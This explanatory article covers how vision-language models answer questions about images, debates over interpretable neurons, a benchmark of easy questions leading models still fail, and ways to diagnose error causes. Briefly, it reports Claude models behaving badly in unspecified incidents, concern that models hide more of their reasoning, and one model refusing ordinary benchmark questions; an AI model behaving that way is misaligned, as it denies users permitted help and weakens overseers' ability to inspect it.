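# Why visual question answering models make silly-looking errors, and whether explanations can locate the cause

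## How visual question answering models work and why their decisions are hard to follow

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. A person supplies a photograph and asks, for example, how many dogs are in it or whether it is raining, and a program answers with a word or a short sentence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) lists several older computer vision problems that VQA includes, such as recognizing objects, counting them and classifying a scene. The question determines which of these problems the program has to solve. These programs can help blind people learn about their surroundings and make image collections easier to search.

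Visual question answering models today are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. They still get some questions wrong that almost anyone could answer, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Researchers have many methods for explaining an answer, from highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it to experimenting on the network's internal activity. Finding the cause of an error is harder than producing an explanation. For the purpose of fixing errors, a cause is a feature of the input, the network or its training that would have changed the wrong answer if it alone had been different. How hard it is to find one depends a good deal on how the models are designed.

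### The task and its scoring rule

VQA-v2, a widely used collection of about 1.1 million questions on 200,000 images, pairs the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" with two similar photographs, one of a red hydrant and one of a black hydrant. A model that always answers "red" when the question mentions a hydrant gets only one of them right. The collection's creators paired images this way because they believed that models could do well on its predecessor, VQA-v1, without using the image. Kabir and colleagues report that "yes" was the answer to 55.86% of the yes/no questions in VQA-v1, and that "2" was the most common answer to questions about number. Researchers call the tendency to give the usual answer to a type of question, whatever the image shows, a language prior.

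Deciding what counts as right takes a rule, since people who answer freely do not all write the same thing. For VQA-v1, ten people answered each question, and the score of a model's answer depends on how many of them gave that same answer:

score = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of annotators who agree with the model. An answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten annotators gave it, two thirds of a point if two did, and a third if one did. (The standard scoring program applies this rule ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results, so three matches score 0.9 and four score 1.) Suppose six annotators wrote "black" for the black hydrant, three wrote "dark gray" and one wrote "red". Without the averaging, "black" and "dark gray" both get full credit, and "red" gets a third of a point.

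The rule rewards agreement with people, which is sensible for a task that people define, but it makes errors harder to study. Kabir and colleagues point out that annotators often disagreed in VQA-v1 and that many of its questions ask for opinions, so some of what the score counts as model error is disagreement among humans. The score is also the same whatever caused the answer. A model could answer "red" for a black hydrant because its encoder misjudged the color, because a red car was parked behind the hydrant, or because it relied on a language prior and ignored the photograph.

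### One question through a current model

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, is a convenient model for following the hydrant question. It is old for this field, but researchers still study it because it is simple, and newer open models keep its general plan. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) used it as the baseline next to InternVL-3.5, a more capable open model from 2025. Both models consist of a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers; an adapter, which converts those lists into a form the language model can take in; and a language decoder, the language model that writes the answer.

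LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side, with three color values per pixel, so it contains 588 numbers. Resizing can remove information. A street photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks about twelvefold, so a distant hydrant 100 pixels wide ends up about eight pixels wide, narrower than a single patch. If its color has blurred into the pavement, no later part of the model can recover it.

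The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match each image with its caption. The encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers that combine information across patches. After the last layer, the list for a patch on the hydrant also contains information about the street around it. CLIP learned from whole images and whole captions, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues note that it struggles with tasks that need pixel-level precision. Most VLMs still get their visual features from it.

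The adapter, a small two-layer network, then converts each list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096, the length used by the language decoder in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. Each new list is called a visual token. LLaVA-1.5 has one visual token per image patch, so the hydrant photograph becomes 576 tokens. InternVL-3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which leaves 256 for a tile of 448 by 448 pixels. But it can cut a large image into several tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole, which gives a small hydrant a better chance of being recognized.

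The language decoder of LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna, a language model with 7 or 13 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. It also splits the question into tokens, roughly one per word, each a list of 4,096 numbers. The decoder receives the visual tokens and then the question tokens in a single sequence. Nothing in the sequence marks where one row of the image grid ends and the next begins. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the decoder still recovers an approximate grid from traces of position left in the visual tokens and from distinctive tokens at the corners.

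The row then passes through 32 layers. Each layer begins with attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. An attention head, the unit that carries it out, multiplies every token's list by three learned tables of numbers to produce three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the head computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

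An attention head compares the query of the token receiving information with the key of each token that could supply some, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It divides each resulting score by the square root of d, the length of a query (128 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5), to keep the scores in a workable range. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The receiving token gets the weighted average of the supplying tokens' values. If three visual tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the word "color", the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head passes on a mixture made up mostly of the value from the best match.

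The decoder has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in total, each with its own learned tables. A token can receive information only from itself and from tokens earlier in the row. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot affect them. Their values at each of the 32 layers are the same whether the user asks about the hydrant or the weather. Kabir and colleagues write that a model must "see" the same image differently for different questions. LLaVA-1.5 does this only in the later tokens, where the heads can draw different information from the same visual tokens depending on the question.

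After attention, each token goes separately through a block of 11,008 neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron combines the token's numbers into a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the token's list. Attention heads also add their results to this list, so it is a running total to which any earlier head or neuron may have contributed.

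After the last layer, the decoder scores each of the 32,000 entries in its vocabulary by comparing the final token's list with a stored list for that entry. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "red" has the highest probability, the answer begins with "red", and the decoder adds that token to the row and repeats the process for the next one. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer repeat this process for more tokens.

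In earlier VQA models, from about 2015 until VLMs displaced them, an image network produced a list of features, a second network encoded the question as another list, and a fusion step combined the two, in simple cases by multiplying them number by number. A final layer then chose from a fixed list of about 3,000 answers, the most frequent ones in the training data. Later versions used attention to filter the image features based on the question. These models were also hard to interpret, but one kind of error was easy to diagnose, because the model could not give the right answer if it was not on the list. A VLM can put together nearly any answer from its vocabulary, so its errors can't be diagnosed this way.

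### Why the computation is hard to follow

Anyone with a suitable computer can download LLaVA-1.5 and print every number it computes while producing the answer "red". In the smaller version, each of the 576 visual tokens is represented by 4,096 numbers after each of the decoder's 32 layers. These alone amount to 576 × 4,096 × 32 = 75,497,472 values for one image. The same count is higher for other models.

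| Model | Visual tokens | Numbers per token | Decoder layers | Values for one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 576 | 4,096 | 32 | about 75 million |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 576 | 5,120 | 40 | about 118 million |
| InternVL-3.5, 8B (six tiles and a thumbnail) | 1,792 | 4,096 | 36 | about 264 million |

These totals leave out the vision encoder, the question tokens, the attention weights and the neuron activations. This many numbers would be manageable if they were labelled. A weather model also produces millions of values, but a meteorologist knows which one is the air pressure over Lisbon. The designers of a VLM choose how many layers it has and how long the lists are, and training then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right next word more probable. Nobody decides or records what the 2,071st number in a visual token is for.

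A concept may also be spread across many numbers. Researchers commonly picture it as a direction, a pattern r across all 4,096 numbers of a token x, whose strength in that token is the sum r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆. If redness works this way, a single number reveals almost nothing about it, because the same number also enters the sums for "metal", "round" and "outdoors". A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so a network could store more concepts than a token has numbers, with a little interference between them. This hypothesis is called superposition.

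Redundancy also makes a model's decisions hard to follow. Heads and neurons all add to a running total, so the same information can reach the answer by several routes, and other parts can compensate when an experimenter removes one. Schaumlöffel and colleagues saw this compensation in InternVL-3.5 when they damaged either the tiles or the thumbnail. A component may therefore have contributed to the original answer even if disabling it leaves the answer unchanged.

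### Two meanings of "black box"

People call VLMs black boxes for two separate reasons. The first is that, as described above, the network is too complex for people to understand, even if they can see every weight and activation. The second is that many VLMs are closed commercial products, so customers can submit a picture and a question and receive text, but cannot inspect the weights or activations.

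LLaVA-1.5 is a black box only because it is complex. Anthropic's Claude models are black boxes to outsiders both because they are complex and because only the company's staff can inspect their internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team is developing methods to inspect a model's internal activations directly, partly out of concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team also investigates why Claude models behaved badly in particular incidents. Outsiders cannot repeat this work on the same models.

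The evidence researchers can gather on VLM errors depends on their access to the model. Anyone can change a question or a photograph and compare a closed product's answers, or study the reasons it writes out. Reading its internal numbers, or changing them to see whether the answer changes, requires access to the network itself. Outside researchers therefore study the internals of open models such as LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen and Gemma, but the strongest models are closed.

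It is hard to judge how much this limits the findings. On the images Schaumlöffel and colleagues used, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 named the target object 58.10% of the time and InternVL-3.5 83.30%, so even two open models can differ widely in how often they make errors. The attention heads that mattered most were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA but in the middle to late layers of InternVL, so an engineer who relied on results from one model to find these heads in the other would look in the wrong layers. But both models depended on a very small set of heads, so the general pattern did carry over. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about recent work with neurons. Nobody outside the companies can check whether that work applies to models with unpublished designs, but it is reasonable to expect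 that some of it does.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Some researchers dispute the claim that neural networks are too complex to interpret. A natural way to study a network is to pick one neuron and collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. Early results discouraged many people. One neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together, seemed to explain them. Much of the field stopped interpreting individual neurons and instead trained a second network to re-express the first one's activity in units that are easier to interpret.

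In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread their own examples, some of which he had helped to find. He now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does so because of a V shape they share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

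For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the tools and models have both changed since then, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Cammarata argues that much of what used to look like a random mixture of responses developed from a single original one. For example, one neuron began by responding to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

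Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what one counts as "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, provides firmer numbers. That model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, they reversed 73%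 of the recoverable damage. They concede that some neurons really are mixed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had examined which inputs activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, activates for two questions that seem unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

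Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public too optimistic a view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the larger picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

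*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another LessWrong post, has the most useful numbers on that last question, which matters most for explaining errors. The study it reports took the 2.9% rise in prediction error as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number grows sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite family. Cammarata's claim is about what each neuron does, so these results don't refute it, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% figure. But a complete account of one token in a large model could have hundreds of thousands of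 entries, even if each one is easy to understand.

Such a list would still not explain the model's answer. Every component in the decoder adds to a running total, so the difference between the scores of "red" and "black" at the last token is, apart from a final rescaling, a sum with one term for each head, each neuron, and the token's starting list of numbers. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, 1,024 terms come from heads and 352,256 from neurons. A researcher can compute every term, but many will be small, some will favor "black", and when the scores are close there may be no single term that decides the outcome. The sum also covers only direct effects. A neuron in the fifth layer may barely change the score of "red" directly and still change which patches a head in the twentieth layer draws on. Such indirect effects are hard to predict from labels because softmax makes the weight on each patch depend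 on how it compares with all the others.

The list of neurons can be short for a narrow task such as making a verb agree with its subject, where a circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control what a language model writes. For facts, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally stand for concepts related to that fact. They conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. The neurons used to answer a question about a photograph are likely to be at least as spread out, because the model needs both facts about hydrants and evidence from the image. These findings also come from text. Visual tokens enter the decoder through the adapter and correspond to no word in the vocabulary, so the same neurons could be harder to describe when they process an image.

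Suppose every neuron had a correct label, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "red" for the black hydrant. Neurons labeled "fire hydrant", "red things" and "street" might be strongly active, and one labeled "dark surfaces" less so. The "red things" neuron could be active because of the car behind the hydrant, because the encoder passed on the wrong color, or because hydrants in the training text were nearly always red. The labels would be the same in each case, so to find the cause, someone would have to remove the car, correct the visual tokens or retrain the model on text with hydrants of other colors, and see which change turned the answer to "black".

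## How often models fail easy visual questions, and what could cause it

The strongest models rarely make errors as plain as calling a black hydrant red, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people usually answer in a minute or two. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

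Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their benchmark has 544 prompts, of which 316 include a picture and the rest are text only. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign with letters in several colors, and the model has to list the color of each word's third letter.

### Questions picked because models fail them

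The researchers started from popular posts on X and Reddit that showed models failing easy tasks. They sorted such failures into 23 skills and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple, with a task and a failure that were easy to explain. It had to be relatable, so people could solve it with common sense or perception and no expertise. It also had to have shock value, meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd next to the model's other abilities.

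A question also had to stump at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote variants that changed names, word order or layout but tested the same skill at the same difficulty, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

This produced 315 families of questions. Four people answered the original question in each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had answered the original correctly. They then audited the other 251 and dropped 115 more, for reasons such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The final benchmark has 136 families, each with the original question and three variants.

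People correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions that passed the filter. The filter inflates this figure because it guaranteed a score of at least 75%, yet 12 of the 18 models still scored higher on a single try. The benchmark is therefore no evidence that people are more accurate than the best models on easy questions in general. People also make mistakes when they work without tools. For example, three of four raters left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence.

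The failure rates also don't carry over to everyday use. Selecting questions that models get wrong pushes the rates up, but the effect of the pictures is unclear. Most came from Google's image generator, Gemini, and ordinary photographs may be harder or easier. Selection also exaggerates recent progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was on the panel of five, scored 60.0% on a single try, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 91.7%. Some of that gain is probably real, but the researchers chose the questions partly because the older model got them wrong.

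### The cost of one mistake

Each model answered every version of a question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

This chance is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four versions, so small differences in accuracy produce large ones in reliability. For example, a model that gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family but a family score of only 1/3.

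| Model | Single try | Family score, all tasks | Family score, math and symbols | Family score, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 69.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The vision column covers identifying colors, counting objects, reading text in pictures, following arrows and reading charts. A few of the failures have causes other than vision. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its overall family score by 4.4 points.

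Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost reliability to prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries and the other half to prompts that it got right on some tries. These two kinds of failure may have different causes, because a model that counts the mugs correctly on five of six tries probably has the information it needs, while one that is wrong on all six may not. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on prompts it consistently gets wrong. Its accuracy is 97.8% with one try and 97.9% when one success in four tries is enough, so it must be failing roughly 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time.

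The researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one prompt in almost every family. This standard is lenient because one correct answer in 16 satisfies it, and a program guessing at random among five possible counts would meet it 97% of the time.

The spread of failures within families gives better evidence. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure have failures in only one of the four versions. Different models also tend to fail the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. Something about that version causes models from three companies to fail. Comparing it with the other three might suggest the cause but can't isolate it, because the versions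 can differ in several ways at once.

### What the models got wrong

The researchers sorted the 5,552 wrong answers by having Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each combination of model and prompt, along with the question, the reference answer and any picture. Claude attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. In another 8%, the tested model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered.

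In 40% of the failed combinations, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly covered or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16%. In 132 cases, nearly all from the smallest models, the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer.

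Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the 18 models, and nobody systematically checked its labels by hand. But a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause to 84% of the combinations and put the share of perception errors at 72%, so the main figure does not depend on one judge.

The makeup of the sample limits what the 73% can show. Pictures accompany 58% of the prompts, so perception errors would make up a large share even if models were equally bad at everything. Weak models also produced most of the errors. Each model's failure rate implies that the five best models contributed about 9% of the wrong answers and the two worst about a third. The breakdown could look different for GPT-6.2 Astra alone.

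A larger problem is that "miscounted objects" describes the wrong answer but not how the model reached it. Suppose a model counts five mugs without steam when there are four. It could have lost a faint wisp of steam when it shrank the picture, or it could have detected the steam but assigned it to the neighboring mug. The judge saw none of the models' internal activity, so it would have given both errors the same label.

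### Extra reasoning helps less with pictures

Models that write out their reasoning can put more or less effort into it, and the researchers ran all 18 at low and high settings. Going from low to high raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on math and symbol tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for following unusual constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects. A few models had lower vision scores at the high setting. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, though some of that drop may be noise because there were only 51 vision families.

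Some reasoning still helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision tasks with reasoning off, 30.5% at the low setting and 29.2% at the high setting. In a model built like LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens are fixed, so longer reasoning can use them again but can't add detail to them. The leading models may have a similar limit, or they may return to the wrong part of the picture each time. Either explanation would fit the results.

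Simple spatial relations fall in between. This is the largest of the benchmark's 20 final categories, with 17 families, and its questions are about whether one thing is inside, behind or on top of another. Extra reasoning added 13.1 points here, perhaps because a model can work out some of these relations in words. Some of the scenes are described only in text, so the category doesn't test vision alone. Across this category and two smaller ones on position and shape, GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 90.1%, Gemini 4 Carbon 73.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 5.7%.

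### Why the errors look absurd

Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with a gold-medal performance by Google's Gemini at the world finals of a university programming contest. Tasks that are easier for people can be harder for models. A person who could win that medal could also count coffee mugs, so people who see a model succeed at something hard assume that it can also do everything they would find easier.

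On all the original questions considered for the benchmark, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on math and symbol tasks (76%). On the questions the researchers kept, the 18 models did best on math and symbols (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Because the question sets differ, the order of the categories can be compared between people and models, but the percentages can't. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest, and did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

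Agreement among people didn't predict the models' accuracy either. The models averaged 89% on originals that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed. An engineer therefore can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to tell which pictures will trip up a model.

The researchers selected for shock value, so the benchmark can't be used to conclude that model errors are typically silly, or to estimate what share of them would surprise people. Answering five mugs instead of four is also not so strange if one doesn't think of the model as an expert.

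### Circles and crossing lines

Interest in such failures grew with "Vision language models are blind", a 2024 paper by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes four tasks from that paper, all using plain two-dimensional drawings. The model has to count how many times two jagged lines cross, identify which letter of a word is circled in red, follow a colored path on a subway-style map, or decide whether circles overlap, touch or are slightly apart.

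The drawings show no familiar scene, which removes most of the clues a model could use to guess the answer. A model can guess where hydrants and cars are likely to be in a street photograph, but it has no similar basis for guessing how many times two lines cross. It may still be biased toward some numbers, but a wrong answer here is harder to attribute to a language prior than a wrong answer about a photograph.

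Small models still made many errors on the test in 2026. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from April of 61.9 for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, 45.4 for InternVL-3.5 at the same size, and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 40.3. These figures are secondhand and cover only inexpensive models. The strongest models have probably improved a great deal but still make some errors, judging by the results on paths and positions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

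*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) groups the circles with other tasks on which people outperform VLMs, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The chicken task is different because the legs may be perfectly visible, but a language prior favors the answer "two". Altered pictures of familiar objects are a standard way to test for reliance on such priors. A benchmark that counted both failures as "visual perception" would mix errors with different causes.

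### A red traffic light called green

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether vision-language models contain the information they fail to use, opens with a red traffic light that a model identifies as green. This error could be dangerous in a self-driving car, and it has at least six possible causes.

| Possible cause | What happened | Change that should remove the error |
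|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference label | The light in question is green, and the person who wrote the answer key got it wrong | Correct the key and leave the model alone |
| Misread question | The model answered about another light, such as the one for pedestrians | Specify the light in the question |
| Language prior | "Green" was the usual answer to such questions in training | Retrain on questions with balanced answers |
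| Representation failure | The model's internal numbers do not contain the information that the light is red | Supply a sharper picture or train a better vision encoder |
| Utilization failure | The internal numbers contain that information, but it does not determine the answer | Make the language decoder draw more on the visual tokens for the light |
| Missing knowledge | The model does not know that the question concerns the lit lamp, and names the color of the painted housing | Explain this in the question |

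Some apparent model errors are caused by wrong labels. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families in their audit, partly because of bad reference answers. After that cleaning, a check with Claude Fable 5.2 flagged only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible. Anyone using a less carefully checked collection should look at the picture and the answer key before examining the network's internals.

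Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer about color, but a more plausible one for a wrong answer about whether a car may turn right. It can also be hard to tell where the knowledge is missing. Gideoni and colleagues built a VLM that failed to recognize a concept that its vision encoder and language model had each learned, because the concept was missing from the paired images and text they used to join the two. Training either part further on the concept would not obviously have helped.

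Some of the causes overlap. Veikherman and colleagues divide all errors into representation failures, in which the model did not encode the evidence for the right answer, and utilization failures, in which it encoded the evidence but still answered incorrectly. A model that encodes the red light but follows a language prior has a utilization failure, and so does one that encodes the light but answers about the pedestrian signal. The term is correct for both but incomplete, since balanced training data might fix the first model and a clearer question might fix the second. It is most useful when neither the question's wording nor a language prior explains why the decoder did not use the encoded evidence.

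Two causes can also combine. Suppose the picture adds 1.0 to the decoder's score for "red", and a language prior adds 1.5 to its score for "green". If nothing else separates the two answers, "green" leads by 0.5, and softmax gives it a probability of about 62%. Either doubling the picture's contribution or halving the prior's would make "red" the more likely answer, so the weak visual signal and the prior both count as causes of the error. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities would also answer "red" about 38% of the time, which is one way to get the unstable results that Kelly and colleagues found.

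### What a diagnosis has to do

Veikherman and colleagues note that representation failures and utilization failures look the same in the final answer but need different repairs. A better encoder would not help a model that already represents the color. To diagnose the traffic-light error, a researcher therefore has to name one of the causes in the table, or a specific combination of them, and correctly predict what change would make the model answer "red".

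The choice of change matters because many changes help for more than one reason. Suppose an engineer suspects a representation failure and enlarges the traffic light in the picture, and the model then answers "red". The larger light gives the encoder more pixels to work with, which could fix a representation failure. But it also fills more visual tokens, making it easier for the decoder to find, so enlarging it could fix a utilization failure too. Specifying the light in the question would be a better test for a misreading, provided the new wording does not hint at the color.

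A single corrected answer is weak evidence for a diagnosis, especially if the model was already right on some of its tries. The engineer would need to repeat the original question to see how often the model fails, then make the same change on other errors, including some with a different diagnosis. If sharper pictures correct the errors attributed to representation failure no more often than the rest, the diagnosis doesn't help the engineer choose a repair.

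## Experiments that change the question or the image

Anyone who can query a model, even a closed one, can test what its answer depends on. The experimenter changes one part of the input, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes. If editing the red car out of the hydrant photograph changes the answer from "red" to "black", the car was a cause of the error. It is hard to find a change that affects only one thing, and to know what to conclude when the answer stays the same.

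### Half a question and many photographs

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models that scored between 54% and 60% on VQA-v1. When shown only the first half of each question, the models gave the same answer as for the full question 40 to 49% of the time and kept 67 to 74% of their full-question accuracy.

The researchers then kept the question the same and changed the photograph, using 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 photographs. For 56% of these questions, the simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs. The two models that used attention to select parts of the image did so for 42% and 40% of the questions.

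A model that gives the same answer for different photographs can still be right, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs and asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow on it. MCB, the best of the three models, scored 73% on questions where it gave the same answer for just over half of the photographs, compared with 60% overall. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the behavior was in some sense "correct" for models trained on such data. Their experiments show how much the models relied on the question, but not which wrong answers this caused.

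### Paired photographs and reversed answers

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) built VQA-v2, the collection with the two hydrants, to make questions harder to answer without the image. They showed workers a question with 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. For example, hardly any photographs show a banana that isn't yellow.

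MCB, trained on the old collection, scored 60.36% on its questions and 54.22% on the balanced ones. A model that received only the question fell by about as much, from 48.21% to 41.40%, so most of MCB's drop probably came from guessing from the question becoming less useful, rather than from harder photographs. Retraining MCB on the same amount of balanced data raised its score on the balanced questions only to 56.08%.

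*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced a harsher test called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", with a version made from each of the two VQA collections. The researchers grouped questions that shared the same opening words and correct answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white", and put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. A model could therefore learn in training that "white" is the usual answer to such questions, then be tested only on ones where "white" is wrong.

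| Method | Score on VQA-v2 | Score on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type of question | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Model that receives only the question | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| SAN, a widely used model with attention | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so MCB did worse than if it had learned nothing about these questions. The answers it had learned in training biased it toward the wrong one.

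This is good evidence that language priors cause errors, because the researchers changed the answers in the training data but kept the same kind of photographs. It is weaker evidence about any single error. A model that has never had "black" as the correct answer to a "What color is the" question may get one wrong because it follows a prior, or because it is bad at combining familiar concepts in new ways. A model in the 2016 study had the second problem when it failed on a green traffic cone because the cones in its training data were other colors.

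### Perception questions behind a reasoning question

An experimenter can also keep the photograph and ask about something the original answer should depend on. A person who judges whether a banana is ripe enough to eat will normally know whether it is green or yellow. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) collected 238,000 such perception questions to go with the reasoning questions in VQA-v2. As a check, they asked people to answer the reasoning questions without seeing the photograph. People got 89.3% right when given the perception questions and their answers, and 52% without them.

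When Pythia, a leading model from 2018, answered the reasoning question correctly, it still got the perception question wrong about 28% of the time. In those cases, it may have reached the correct reasoning answers by a shortcut, or from some other clue, such as black spots on a banana.

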